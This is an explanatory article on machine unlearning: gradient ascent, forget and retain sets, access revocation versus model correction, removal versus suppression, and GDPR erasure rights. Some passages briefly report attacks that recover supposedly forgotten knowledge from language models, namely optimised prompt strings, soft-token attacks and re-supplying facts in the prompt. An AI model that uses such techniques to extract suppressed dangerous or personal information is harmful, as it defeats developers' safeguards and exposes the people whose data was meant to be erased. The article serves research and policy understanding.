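# Why Models Are Made to Unlearn: Access Revocation and Model Correction

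## What machine unlearning is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that certain data no longer influences it, or so that it no longer shows a certain behaviour, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Requests for unlearning come from people who want their personal data removed from a model, from publishers and artists whose works were used to train one, and from developers who find that their model has learned errors, toxic language or dangerous knowledge. The original problem was narrower: somebody deletes a few records from the training data of a small model and wants the model that would have resulted without them. Most of the field's vocabulary still comes from that case.

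### How examples become parameters

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier may have a few million parameters, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Training starts with the parameters at random values. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, compares its answers with the right ones, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong they are. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. This lowers the loss on that batch, and the program goes on to the next one. A training run repeats this step, called gradient descent, many thousands of times.

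After training, only the parameters remain. Each example has changed nearly all of them slightly, and later examples have changed the same ones again. An operator can delete one row from a database and leave the others as they were, but a model has no rows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly identify and delete one training example from a model's parameters.

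Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, trace the difficulty of unlearning to how training works. The program draws batches at random and in random order, so one example's contribution mixes with those of the other examples in its batch. Training is also incremental. Each update starts from where the previous one left the model, so the update for one example affects all the later ones. Even if an engineer had logged the original update and could subtract it, its effects on later updates would remain.

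Deleting the stored files does not solve this, because the model trained on them remains. Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks on trained models can reveal whether a given record was in the training data, and can sometimes extract private information about it.

### Forget set, retain set, retrained model

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs of faces to sort people into age groups. Ten of the photographs show the same man, and he withdraws them. Those ten are the forget set, the examples that an unlearning method is given to remove from the model's training. The other 9,990 are the retain set, whose effect on the model is meant to be preserved. The retrained model is what the company would get by running the same training procedure again from random parameters on only the retain set. Researchers use it as the standard of comparison because the man's photographs cannot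 have influenced it. An unlearning method starts from the existing model and is meant to produce the retrained model, or something close to it, with much less computation.

The example resembles the scenario of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which an age predictor is trained on facial images and a group of users then asks for their data to be deleted. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 1,100 teams took part and that methods could use no more than roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. A similar age-estimation dataset, in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023), starts from 11,564 images and divides the training photographs by person, so that nobody appears in both the forget set and the retain set. If an eleventh photograph of the man were in the retain set,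 even a model retrained without the forget set would have learned from his face.

A retrained model may well classify the ten withdrawn photographs correctly. It has 9,990 other faces to go on, and if the man looks his age it will probably place him where it would place any stranger who looks like him. Unlearning in this classic sense takes away only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set, a point on which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, insist. To express how much that is for a single example, they use a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020:

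memorisation of example i = Pr[a model trained with i gives i its label] − Pr[a model trained without i gives i its label]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. For an ordinary picture of the man, both might be about 0.95 (the figures here are invented). The score is then close to zero, and there is almost nothing to unlearn. Suppose instead that one of the ten pictures has the wrong label, "over 70" when he was 40. A model trained on that picture might reproduce the label nine times out of ten, while a model trained without it almost never would. The score is then near 0.9, and there is much more to unlearn.

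A method that makes the classifier fail on all ten photographs has therefore gone too far. The retrained model would not make those mistakes, and an unusual failure on exactly those ten could even reveal that they were withdrawn.

Retraining with different random seeds produces slightly different parameters, so unlearning is evaluated by comparing the distribution of models it produces with the distribution that retraining produces. Exact unlearning guarantees by design the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. For neural networks, this means retraining all or part of the model, for example one of several sub-models that were each trained on a separate share of the data. Approximate unlearning uses less computation to change the existing model and aims to make it resemble a retrained one, with or without a statistical guarantee.

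The company might as well retrain a classifier of this size. The reason to consider anything else is the cost of retraining, which Bogen and colleagues describe as often prohibitive for today's largest models. Thousands of people may also make requests at different times. A company can collect these requests and retrain once for the whole batch, but it then has to retrain again for the next batch.

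### Gradient ascent on one side, descent on the other

The basic approximate method is gradient ascent. It computes the gradient on the forget set as in training, but moves the parameters along it instead of against it, so that the loss on those examples rises. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the rationale: the original training lowered the loss on all the data, including the forget set, so raising it on the forget set should approximately undo that part of the training and leave a model similar to one trained on the retain set alone.

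Ascent by itself tends to damage everything else, because the same parameters serve all 10,000 photographs. Many methods therefore pair it with ordinary descent on the retain set. As a single objective:

minimise over θ:  − L_F(θ) + λ · L_R(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L_F for the average loss on the ten withdrawn photographs (the forget set) and L_R for the average loss on the 9,990 others (the retain set). The first term has a minus sign, so minimizing the total pushes the forget-set loss up, while the second term keeps the retain-set loss low. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. With λ = 1 this is the objective that *SIMU* (2025) calls "gradient difference", and setting λ = 0 leaves only gradient ascent on the forget-set loss.

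In the face example, one round goes like this:

1. The program runs the ten withdrawn photographs through the classifier and computes the gradient of their average loss, ∇L_F.
2. It draws a batch of retained photographs, perhaps 64, and uses them to estimate the gradient of the retain loss, ∇L_R.
3. It changes the parameters to θ + η∇L_F − ηλ∇L_R, where η is a small step size.
4. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until accuracy on the retained photographs starts to suffer.

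The two parts of the update in step 3 often conflict. To a first approximation, the ascent part changes the retain loss by η(∇L_F · ∇L_R), the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. When the gradients point in similar directions, this product is positive, and forgetting the ten photographs makes the classifier worse on the others. This is to be expected with faces, since much of what helps to judge one man's age helps to judge another's. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) addresses the problem by allowing only forgetting perturbations that are perpendicular to the retain gradient. The dot product is then zero, so a small perturbation should hardly change the retain loss.

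*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) shows how bad the damage can get in an experiment on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The forget set was a subgroup of women picked out by age and eyewear. Gradient ascent drove accuracy on this set to essentially zero, but it also reduced accuracy to chance on the most similar retained photographs, which showed other women with the same expression. The experiment was designed to be a hard case, and forgetting ten photographs out of 10,000 would usually do less harm, but the mechanism is the same.

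The objective also has no stopping point, because nothing in the formula refers to the retrained model. A common loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the company's model gives the right age group for one of the withdrawn photographs a probability of 0.99 (a loss of about 0.01), and the retrained model would give it 0.90 (a loss of about 0.11). The ascent should stop when p reaches 0.90, but the first term keeps improving without limit as p falls further, to 0.001 (a loss of 6.9) and below.

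The subtitle of *Negative Preference Optimization* includes the phrase "catastrophic collapse". As one precaution, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size for the forget set than for the retain set. This slows the rise in loss on the forget set and makes training more stable, but it doesn't determine where the rise should stop.

### From support vector machines to language models

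Researchers first removed single examples from trained models to save computing time. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) showed how to remove one example from a support vector machine, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The machine has one coefficient for each training example, and only examples with coefficients above zero affect the boundary. The algorithm lowers the unwanted example's coefficient to zero in steps, adjusting the others at each step so that the solution stays optimal for the remaining data. The final classifier is exactly the one that retraining without the example would produce.

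Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted unlearning for leave-one-out testing, which means removing each example in turn and checking whether a model built from the rest still classifies it correctly. Done naively, this takes one training run per example. Privacy was not part of their purpose. The method does not work for neural networks, because they have no coefficient that belongs to a single example.

The name "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, though Cauwenberghs and Poggio had already used the word "unlearning". Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on its data only through a small number of stored sums. To forget an example, the system subtracts that example's share from each sum and recomputes the model. In their own version of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting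 one polluted sample took over a day by retraining and less than a second by subtraction. A deep network's gradients are also sums over examples, but training computes each gradient at parameters that earlier examples have already changed, so there is no short list of stored sums to correct.

Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "machine unlearning", had several reasons for wanting systems to forget. One was privacy. They cite the 171,183 links that Google had removed by October 2014, after the European Union's highest court ruled in favour of a "right to be forgotten". Another was security, since an attacker who adds doctored samples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the operator then needs to remove those samples. A third was unwanted recommendations. After a friend borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", the lab member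 kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had deleted the search.

Privacy nonetheless drove most of the early research. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read this right as covering trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen and colleagues consider that reading unsettled. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how the field then moved from small networks trained on face images to giant language models trained on paywalled, copyrighted, toxic and dangerous text.

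Language models changed what people wanted from unlearning. Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a language model can produce almost any text, so developers wanted to control its output as well as its training data. In their 2026 paper, Triantafillou and colleagues list what researchers now try to "unlearn": passages from the Harry Potter books, the styles of particular artists, toxic language, backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker), and knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Much of this work starts from a large model whose training data the researchers do not control. The examples in the forget set may therefore never have been in the training data, in which case retraining without them would produce the same kind of model.

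Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "unlearning" for the original problem of deleting a precisely specified set of training data and judging the result against retraining. They would call other work now called unlearning suppression, editing or alignment. Liu uses the term for all of this work and divides it by motive into access revocation and model correction.

The ten photographs show why the motive for unlearning might matter. The man who withdraws them wants nothing of his left in the model, and he doesn't care whether its age estimates get better or worse. Suppose instead that he never wrote to the company, and that it discovers the same ten photographs are labelled with the wrong ages. It would put them in the forget set and might well run the same ascent and descent. But it wants better estimates, and it would welcome it if the method also undid the effect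 of other mislabelled photographs that nobody has found yet. Both jobs are called unlearning, but it is not at all clear that one method, or one test of success, can serve for both.

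## The two families, and how they differ from removal and suppression

### Borrowed data and faulty models

In May 2024 Liu proposed two kinds of reasons for wanting a model to unlearn something. One is access revocation, which treats data as "borrowed", possibly without permission. A company trains a model on somebody's photographs or articles, the owner asks for them back, and the company returns them by unlearning. His examples are private and copyrighted data.

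Liu admits that the loan is an odd one, because training in effect uses the data up, as people use up food. In his example, Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake. Alice would much rather have money or another cheesecake than have Bob regurgitate the old one, which he may already have digested. Liu takes this as a reason to consider data markets, in which companies would pay owners well enough that few would want to withdraw their data. That could suit a newspaper that already sells its archive, but it would do less for the man who withdrew ten photographs of his face from the age classifier. Liu also grants that some data, such as a person's chat history, may have no equivalent.

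For owners who do want their data back, he suggests retraining in batches. Many providers already retrain their base models to keep them up to date, and lawmakers could require this and set the deadlines, which would make the companies pay for it. Until the next run finishes, though, everyone keeps using a model trained on the withdrawn data.

Liu's other family is model correction, where "the model was trained on something undesirable and we'd like to fix it". This can apply even if nobody has complained. He mentions toxicity, bias, and outdated or dangerous knowledge. He also lists safety uses that nobody has yet achieved to general satisfaction, such as removing backdoors, deception and power-seeking tendencies. For these he would treat unlearning as one tool alongside content filters and alignment fine-tuning (further training that steers a model towards acceptable answers). A developer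 would compare them on cost and flexibility, and a lack of guarantees would not by itself rule out unlearning.

### Whether the law requires either

Liu argues from this division that people can be more lenient about correction, because the edit is "more of a desire than a necessity mandated by law". He compares it to accuracy in an image classifier, which everyone wants but which isn't guaranteed. Developers who correct a model can therefore rely on tests instead of formal proofs, as they already do when they release models they consider "sufficiently safe". He adds that toxic or inaccurate output can also cause real harm.

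The legal part of this argument is doubtful. Some training material is itself illegal, and Bogen and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as a case where a developer may have to remove data from the training set, even though doing so will not be enough. That duty applies even if nobody requests removal. They also point to Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, which covers correcting personal data as well as deleting it. They suggest that a developer might comply by replacing the wrong record with the right one and retraining. In that case, the request comes from a data subject who wants an error corrected.

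Dangerous knowledge is a less clear case. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the chance that a model makes such weapons easier to obtain, but a recital only explains a law's rules. An American executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used similar language. Neither text prescribes unlearning in the passages Bogen and colleagues quote. A developer required to keep a model from helping a poisoner could perhaps comply by using a filter instead.

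Revocation is less of a legal necessity than Liu's contrast suggests. Even if the right to erasure applies to trained models, it has limits. Bogen and colleagues note that some laws make allowances when deletion would take "disproportionate effort", and that some make exceptions, such as for publicly available information. Later in the same essay, Liu says that under American copyright law, a company doesn't need to unlearn a work if training on it counts as fair use.

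A better reason for leniency is that many faults come in degrees. A chatbot that insults one user in ten thousand is an improvement on one that insults one in a hundred, and it hardly matters whether anyone can prove this formally. But this reason does not cover every correction, because a model that gives out a workable weapon recipe even once may already have done the worst it could do. Some researchers want stricter evidence for corrections in general. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adopts both of Liu's families and proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning for both, partly so that developers can show regulators that they have made a correction.

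### Five questions that separate the families

The table below is the author's own. Liu does not set his families out in this form, and the answers describe the typical case.

| Question | Access revocation | Model correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the change? | The data subject or the rights holder | The developer, or anyone with a stake in how the model behaves, such as users and regulators |
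| What do they specify? | Data: these photographs, those articles | A behaviour or a piece of knowledge, often with a few examples to illustrate it |
| What counts as success? | The model is like one trained without the data, even if its answers stay the same | The fault is gone, including in cases that nobody listed, and the model otherwise works as before |
| What evidence is owed? | Grounds for the owner to believe that the data are out, ideally a guarantee that comes with the procedure | Test results that show the fault to be rare enough for the intended use |
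| What is a partial result worth? | Little to the owner: if nine photographs of ten are out, the company is still using one without permission | Often a good deal, unless a single failure can do the whole harm |

The question of what people specify causes most of the technical trouble. Triantafillou and colleagues put it in terms of two different reference models. Let D be the training data and S the forget set, and let S_full be every example in D that shows the unwanted behaviour. Write A(X) for the model that results from training on a dataset X. Then:

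- to take out the given examples, aim for A(D without S);
- to take out the behaviour, aim for A(D without S_full), given only S.

They would call the first task "untraining", and their main example of it is privacy requests. They would keep "unlearning" for the second task, and their example is removing dangerous behaviour.

Suppose that, in the face example, one careless annotator put wrong ages on the man's ten photographs and on forty others that nobody has noticed. The goal of a withdrawal is a model trained on the 9,990 photographs that aren't the man's. The goal of a repair is a model trained on only the 9,950 without the annotator's errors, but the company knows of just ten of the fifty errors. The two goals are the same only when the company has found all fifty.

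Repair is harder still because S does not determine S_full, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Ten photographs of a 40-year-old man labelled "over 70" might represent one annotator's errors, wrong labels in general, or pictures of this particular man. Yoon and colleagues find the same problem in language models. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry too. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Yoon and colleagues call the choice of scope a policy because someone has to make it and no dataset contains it.

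It can also be hard to identify everything a withdrawal covers. Liu observes that the *New York Times* could name its articles but could never list all the places where other people quote or rework them. The newspaper can still say what it owns, even if finding it all is hard, whereas with a behaviour, people may disagree about what they are looking for.

### Stale and poisoned data

Writers do not always divide cases between access revocation and model correction in the same way. Liu places stale knowledge under correction and also connects safety uses, including poisoned models, with correction. *Unlearning*, a 2025 lecture by Shmatikov, places stale data and "poisoned or mislabeled data" under revocation, alongside the right to be forgotten. It also places copyrighted training data under revocation, but treats outputs that violate copyright as a matter of correcting model behaviour, along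 with toxic and biased outputs.

Liu sorts cases of unlearning by who asks for them. Cleaning out a doctored malware sample counts as correction because nobody, including the attacker who planted it, asks to withdraw it. Shmatikov seems to sort by what the engineer has to work on. A doctored sample is training data to be removed, while a chatbot's near-copy of a novel is output to be suppressed. He does not keep to this throughout, since "corrupted training inputs" also appear under correction, as a matter of debugging. It is hard to see how those differ from the poisoned and mislabelled data on his other list.

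The right response to a complaint seems to depend on how the complaint is classified. Suppose a publisher finds that a model recites its books. Under Liu's scheme, the publisher is a rights holder and can ask whether the books are still in the model. Under Shmatikov's scheme, the recitation is a fault in the output, so a company could reasonably think it had dealt with the complaint once the recitation stopped.

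Liu's classification has the advantage of leaving the choice of technique open. Shmatikov describes revocation with the verb "remove" and most of correction with the verb "suppress", so his families are almost names for two techniques, which were already named in a paper that he and Liu both helped write.

### Removal and suppression

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers call unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. The straightforward way to do this is to retrain the model without that data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, regardless of what the parameters still hold.

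A developer can suppress an output by changing the model, for example with more training, or by changing the system around it. Output filters check an answer before the user sees it, and input filters check the question before it reaches the model. The developer can also use a system prompt, an instruction added to every conversation, to tell the model to avoid a subject. Bogen and colleagues think that most methods now described as unlearning for generative models are suppression, and that they have more in common with alignment than with forgetting.

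An example in the paper's appendix shows what each goal can reach. The training text includes the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", which Bogen and colleagues call observed information because the model sees it directly during training. The text also says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and, elsewhere, that Susan lives in Philadelphia. From these, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which is latent information because no sentence in the training data states it. The inference may be false, for example if Carlos joins the party by video. What they call higher-order concepts, such as an artistic style or the ability to reason mathematically, are at the far end of the same scale.

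Removal works only on observed information, because a developer can't delete a conclusion that isn't written in the training set. Suppression can target any of the three, with varying success.

Changing a model's parameters does not always remove data, because much suppression works that way too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more detailed list of places where data can be stored in a system in use. Susan's number might be in the source files, a search index, a cache, an assistant's memory of earlier conversations and the parameters, and each of these needs its own operation. The survey warns that a parameter change does not by itself establish success, and that a passed test supports a claim of removal only for the paths, conditions and times that the test covered.

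### Five mismatches and one telephone number

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what its methods can do. They explain one using the example of a telephone number, which can also illustrate the other four. Suppose Susan asks a company to make its chatbot forget her number.

The first mismatch is that suppressing an output is not a substitute for removing the data. The company adds a filter that blocks the string 555-123-4567. The number is still in the parameters, and a user might get it out by asking for the digits as words or in reverse order. If a law required the company to take Susan's data out of the training set, adding the filter would not satisfy it. The filter also has to contain the number to recognise it, so the company must keep the number Susan asked it to forget. Liu notes a similar problem with system prompts. To tell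 a model to pretend that it doesn't know an obscure person's address, the developer has to write the address into the prompt, and the model may leak it in a later answer.

The company then retrains without the sentence, but removing data does not guarantee that the output disappears, which is the second mismatch. The new model was trained on plenty of other telephone numbers and can generate new ones, including Susan's by chance. In this case it very probably would, because 555-123-4567 is a stock dummy number that a model may well produce when generating a made-up one. The company also has to decide what to delete. Deleting only the one sentence would miss a club's contact list with the same digits, while deleting every telephone number would remove much more of the model's knowledge than anyone intended. Characters such as Spiderman make this decision harder, since nobody can say exactly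 which images contain them.

Third, a model's outputs depend on the user's prompt as well as on what the model has learned, so removing information from the model may not keep it out of the outputs. Researchers usually test unlearning by prompting the model and checking its answers. If a user pastes in an old staff list with numbers but no names, and mentions Susan's department and office, the retrained model could work out which number is hers. In a more serious example from Bogen and colleagues, a user supplies someone's address and demographic details, and the model infers her state of health from what it learned about similar people. Shumailov and others call this "ununlearning", because the prompt brings back the knowledge that the developer took out.

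The fourth mismatch is between a model's output and how people use it, which no change to the parameters can account for in advance. A colleague may want Susan's phone number to wish her a happy birthday, while a stalker may want it to harass her. Even if the model withholds the number, it might name her employer, whose switchboard will put the stalker through.

The last mismatch concerns side effects. A filter broad enough to catch every way of writing Susan's number may also block a doctor's surgery whose number differs by one digit. Retraining a model to remove one set of facts may also change its answers about others that seem unrelated.

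The importance of each mismatch differs between the two families. If Susan objects that the company used her data without her consent, the first is decisive, and the second and third may matter little to her. Bogen and colleagues likewise say that where consent is the issue, it may be acceptable for a model to keep making inferences about a person from data the company obtained properly. The order is nearly reversed for a developer who wants to keep a model from helping to build a weapon. The developer has little reason to care whether a text still influences the parameters so long as the model gives no dangerous answers, but a user can defeat the developer's efforts by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

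The fourth mismatch applies equally to search engines and library books, so one could fairly object that it is not a fault of unlearning. But Bogen and colleagues are replying to people who had hoped unlearning would do more. They quote the expectation, in a 2024 international scientific report, that unlearning would help remove capabilities that "could aid malicious users in making explosives, bioweapons, chemical weapons, and cyberattacks".

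### What designers intend and what their methods do

If removal and suppression are different goals, one might expect to choose a method by looking up which goal it serves. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, offers a catalogue of this kind. It groups methods by their designers' goals, whereas earlier surveys grouped them by technique.

The "removal-intended" group consists mainly of gradient ascent and its many variants. It also includes task arithmetic, in which an engineer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, notes how the parameters have moved, and shifts the original model the opposite way:

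θ_new = θ_0 − λ(θ_T − θ_0)

Here θ_0 are the original parameters, θ_T those of the copy, and λ > 0 sets the size of the step.

The "suppression-intended" group is more varied. Some of its methods train a model to reply "I don't know" or to give plausible wrong answers. Others push the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when the unwanted subject comes up, attach a small extra module to the model, or leave the model unchanged and act on the prompt or the answer. Using an extra module can defeat a method's purpose, because the engineer freezes the original parameters. Even if she trains the module with gradient ascent, those parameters still hold everything the model knew.

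Ren and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. But much of their survey casts doubt on whether the methods intended for removal remove anything. They find no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent erases the influence of data from a language model, and no direct evidence that it does. They also review work by Yuan and colleagues, who recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from unlearned models by adding optimised strings to the prompts.

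When Thaker and colleagues put a question about forgotten material next to an ordinary question that the model could normally answer, the model failed on the ordinary question too. Ignorance of one subject should not have that effect. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the forgotten material and has learned to answer badly when it appears.

Measurements inside the model fit this reading. Researchers compared a model's internal activity on three groups of similar questions about invented authors: those it had learned and then unlearned, those it had learned and kept, and those it had never seen. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen questions still produced similar activity, while the unlearned ones produced activity very different from both. One would expect a retrained model to show similar activity for the unlearned and never-seen questions, since it would have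 seen neither.

Chen and colleagues found that "soft token" attacks, which adjust the numbers that a model receives in place of words, can make it produce text that it never learned. When such an attack produces a forgotten fact, the fact may therefore have come from the attacker rather than the model. This does not explain the results of the experiment with paired questions, which used ordinary prompts.

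Later work supports this. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that methods can reduce a model's accuracy on the forget set to 0% while leaving the information fully restorable from its internal representations. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks methods on three levels by how thoroughly they make a model forget, and places most gradient-based methods on the lowest, behavioural suppression. According to the paper, that level should hold against attackers who can only send prompts, but only under standard conditions. Yoon and colleagues also classify gradient ascent as output suppression.

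Gradient ascent thus appears under removal in one catalogue and under suppression in two others. Ren and colleagues classify methods by the designers' aim, while the other two catalogues classify them by effect, so the catalogues do not contradict each other. For a person who has withdrawn her data, the classification by effect is the one to consult, because she gains nothing from the designer's aim.

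Ren and colleagues also suggest that many commercial settings do not need true removal, and that it will be enough if the model no longer reproduces the knowledge "under expected usage conditions". This seems right for a shop's chatbot that quotes last year's prices, but it is much less convincing when the reason for unlearning is that somebody may use the model in ways its developer did not expect.

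### Why the motive does not choose the method

The division by motive and the division by technical goal are independent of each other, and each of the four combinations occurs:

| | Removal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| **Access revocation** | Susan withdraws her consent, and the company retrains without her records | Strangers keep getting Susan's number from the chatbot, and the company blocks it with a filter |
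| **Model correction** | The company retrains its age classifier without the photographs that have wrong labels | A developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for the synthesis of a toxic molecule |

In both of the top cells, the same woman is asking about the same number, but her complaint is different. A filter does not address a complaint about lack of consent, and retraining may not stop the telephone calls if those are what she objects to. She may well have both complaints, and then the remedies conflict, because the filter needs a copy of the number that she wants the company to delete.

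In the bottom row, the choice depends on where the fault comes from. The wrong labels are observed information, so the company can remove them once it has found them. The recipe for the molecule, however, may not be in the training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, so a developer who insisted on removal would have to remove high-school chemistry. Suppression is then the only realistic choice. But not every safety correction calls for suppression, since they also mention material that a developer might be able to remove because it is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus.

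Who runs the model also matters. A company can put a filter in front of a model it keeps on its own servers, but if it publishes the parameters, it can't make the people who download them use a filter, whatever its reasons for wanting one.

A claim to removal can extend to general abilities a model gained from the withdrawn data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorisation and later has to unlearn them. The developer could easily make the model fail on the questions in that dataset, but the solutions may also have made it better at mathematics in general. That improvement is also an influence of the withdrawn data, so the developer may keep it only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too. An output filter could not meet this requirement unless it stopped the model from doing mathematics.

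Sometimes a single method serves both motives. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, access revocation means removing features, as when an owner wants the faces in her pictures blanked out and the rest left in. Correction means removing classes, as when a developer wants a classifier to lose the category "gun". This division isn't strict, since people also withdraw whole photographs and developers also repair single records. The scheme uses the same retraining procedure for both jobs. The developer keeps a large table of bits, one for each pixel, label or sample, and sets different bits for each job to control which of these units count when the model trains again.

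## Requests to erase personal data

If the company refuses to remove the man's ten photographs from its age classifier, he needs a legal right to insist. In the European Union, he could invoke Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to erasure" or "right to be forgotten". It applies against a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Lawmakers wrote it with databases in mind, and data protection authorities disagree about whether it applies to trained models.

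### Grounds, exceptions and the one-month limit

Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased only on certain grounds. *The right to erasure*, a public guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains most of them. A person has this right if the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, if it used the data unlawfully, or if she has withdrawn her consent and the controller has no other lawful basis for using the data. She also has it if she objects to the use of her data and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing is sufficient whatever the controller's reasons. Article 17 also covers data that another law requires the controller to erase, and data that an online service collected from a child.

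Developers who collect text from the web to train AI models rarely ask the people in it for permission. They tend to rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a controller to use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Someone whose blog is in such a dataset has no consent to withdraw, so she has to object or show that the developer acted unlawfully. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne, ruling in summary proceedings, accepted legitimate interest as a basis when it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users could still object, but an objection made after a training run can only keep their posts out of later runs.

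A controller can refuse erasure if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. The first exception covers a newspaper's archive and might also cover a chatbot's answer about the same events, though the company running the chatbot would have to argue that it does.

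The controller must erase the data without undue delay and tell the person within one month what it has done. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. This is a short time to retrain a large model, and it may also be too short to find the data. A developer with billions of web pages may not know which of the many people called Anna Schmidt sent the request, or which pages are about her.

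### What the court asked of Google

The best-known erasure case concerned a search engine. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. On 13 May 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Google Spain* that people can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name. The court applied the directive that preceded the GDPR. The notices stayed on the newspaper's site, and a search for other words could still find them.

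The right that inspired a decade of research on removal became famous through a case about what unlearning researchers would call suppression. Google changed its answer to one kind of query, and the information stayed where it was. Bogen and colleagues draw the same lesson from a second Google judgment, in 2019. The court required delisting on the search engine's versions for EU member states, but not on every version worldwide. Google also had to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the name, but did not necessarily have to delete anything from its storage. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest equivalent for a generative model.

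A language model differs from a search index, which consists of separate entries. Google can remove the link between one name and one web address without changing other results, and anyone can check the removal with a search. A language model has no separate entry for Costeja González to remove. It may generate a new sentence about his debt each time, without linking to the notice or giving its 1998 date. A provider can block his name altogether, but this also blocks answers about his court case, which is what most people asking about him now want to know about.

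### Does a model contain personal data?

The argument for applying Article 17 to models has two premises:

1. The right to erasure covers personal data.
2. A model trained on personal data contains personal data.
3. Therefore the right reaches the model.

Only the second premise is disputed, since the first just restates the law. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

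The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) rejects the idea that language models store personal data. A program first splits the training text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that express how the tokens relate to each other. As a result, the model tends to put "ller" after "Mü" in some contexts and "he" in others, to make "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the Commissioner's view, this tendency is a fact about language and contains no information about any particular Mia Müller.

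The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and each of these points to a particular person or to something of theirs. Hamburg finds no such targeted link in tokens or in the numbers that relate them. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas no key restores a model's training data. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

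People have extracted names and addresses from language models, but Hamburg argues that this does not prove the models store personal data, for two reasons. First, a model can produce a true statement by coincidence, such as the dummy telephone number 555-123-4567. Second, under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if somebody can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise, and checking whether the output is real requires access to the training data. The paper mentions one attack whose queries cost only 200 dollars, but adds that this figure leaves out the researchers' skill and time, and the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results.

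The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit together, took a different view five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous in every case. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Authorities therefore have to examine each model. To count as anonymous, it must pass two tests, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

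- the likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant too.

Some models fail by design. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person in order to mimic her voice.

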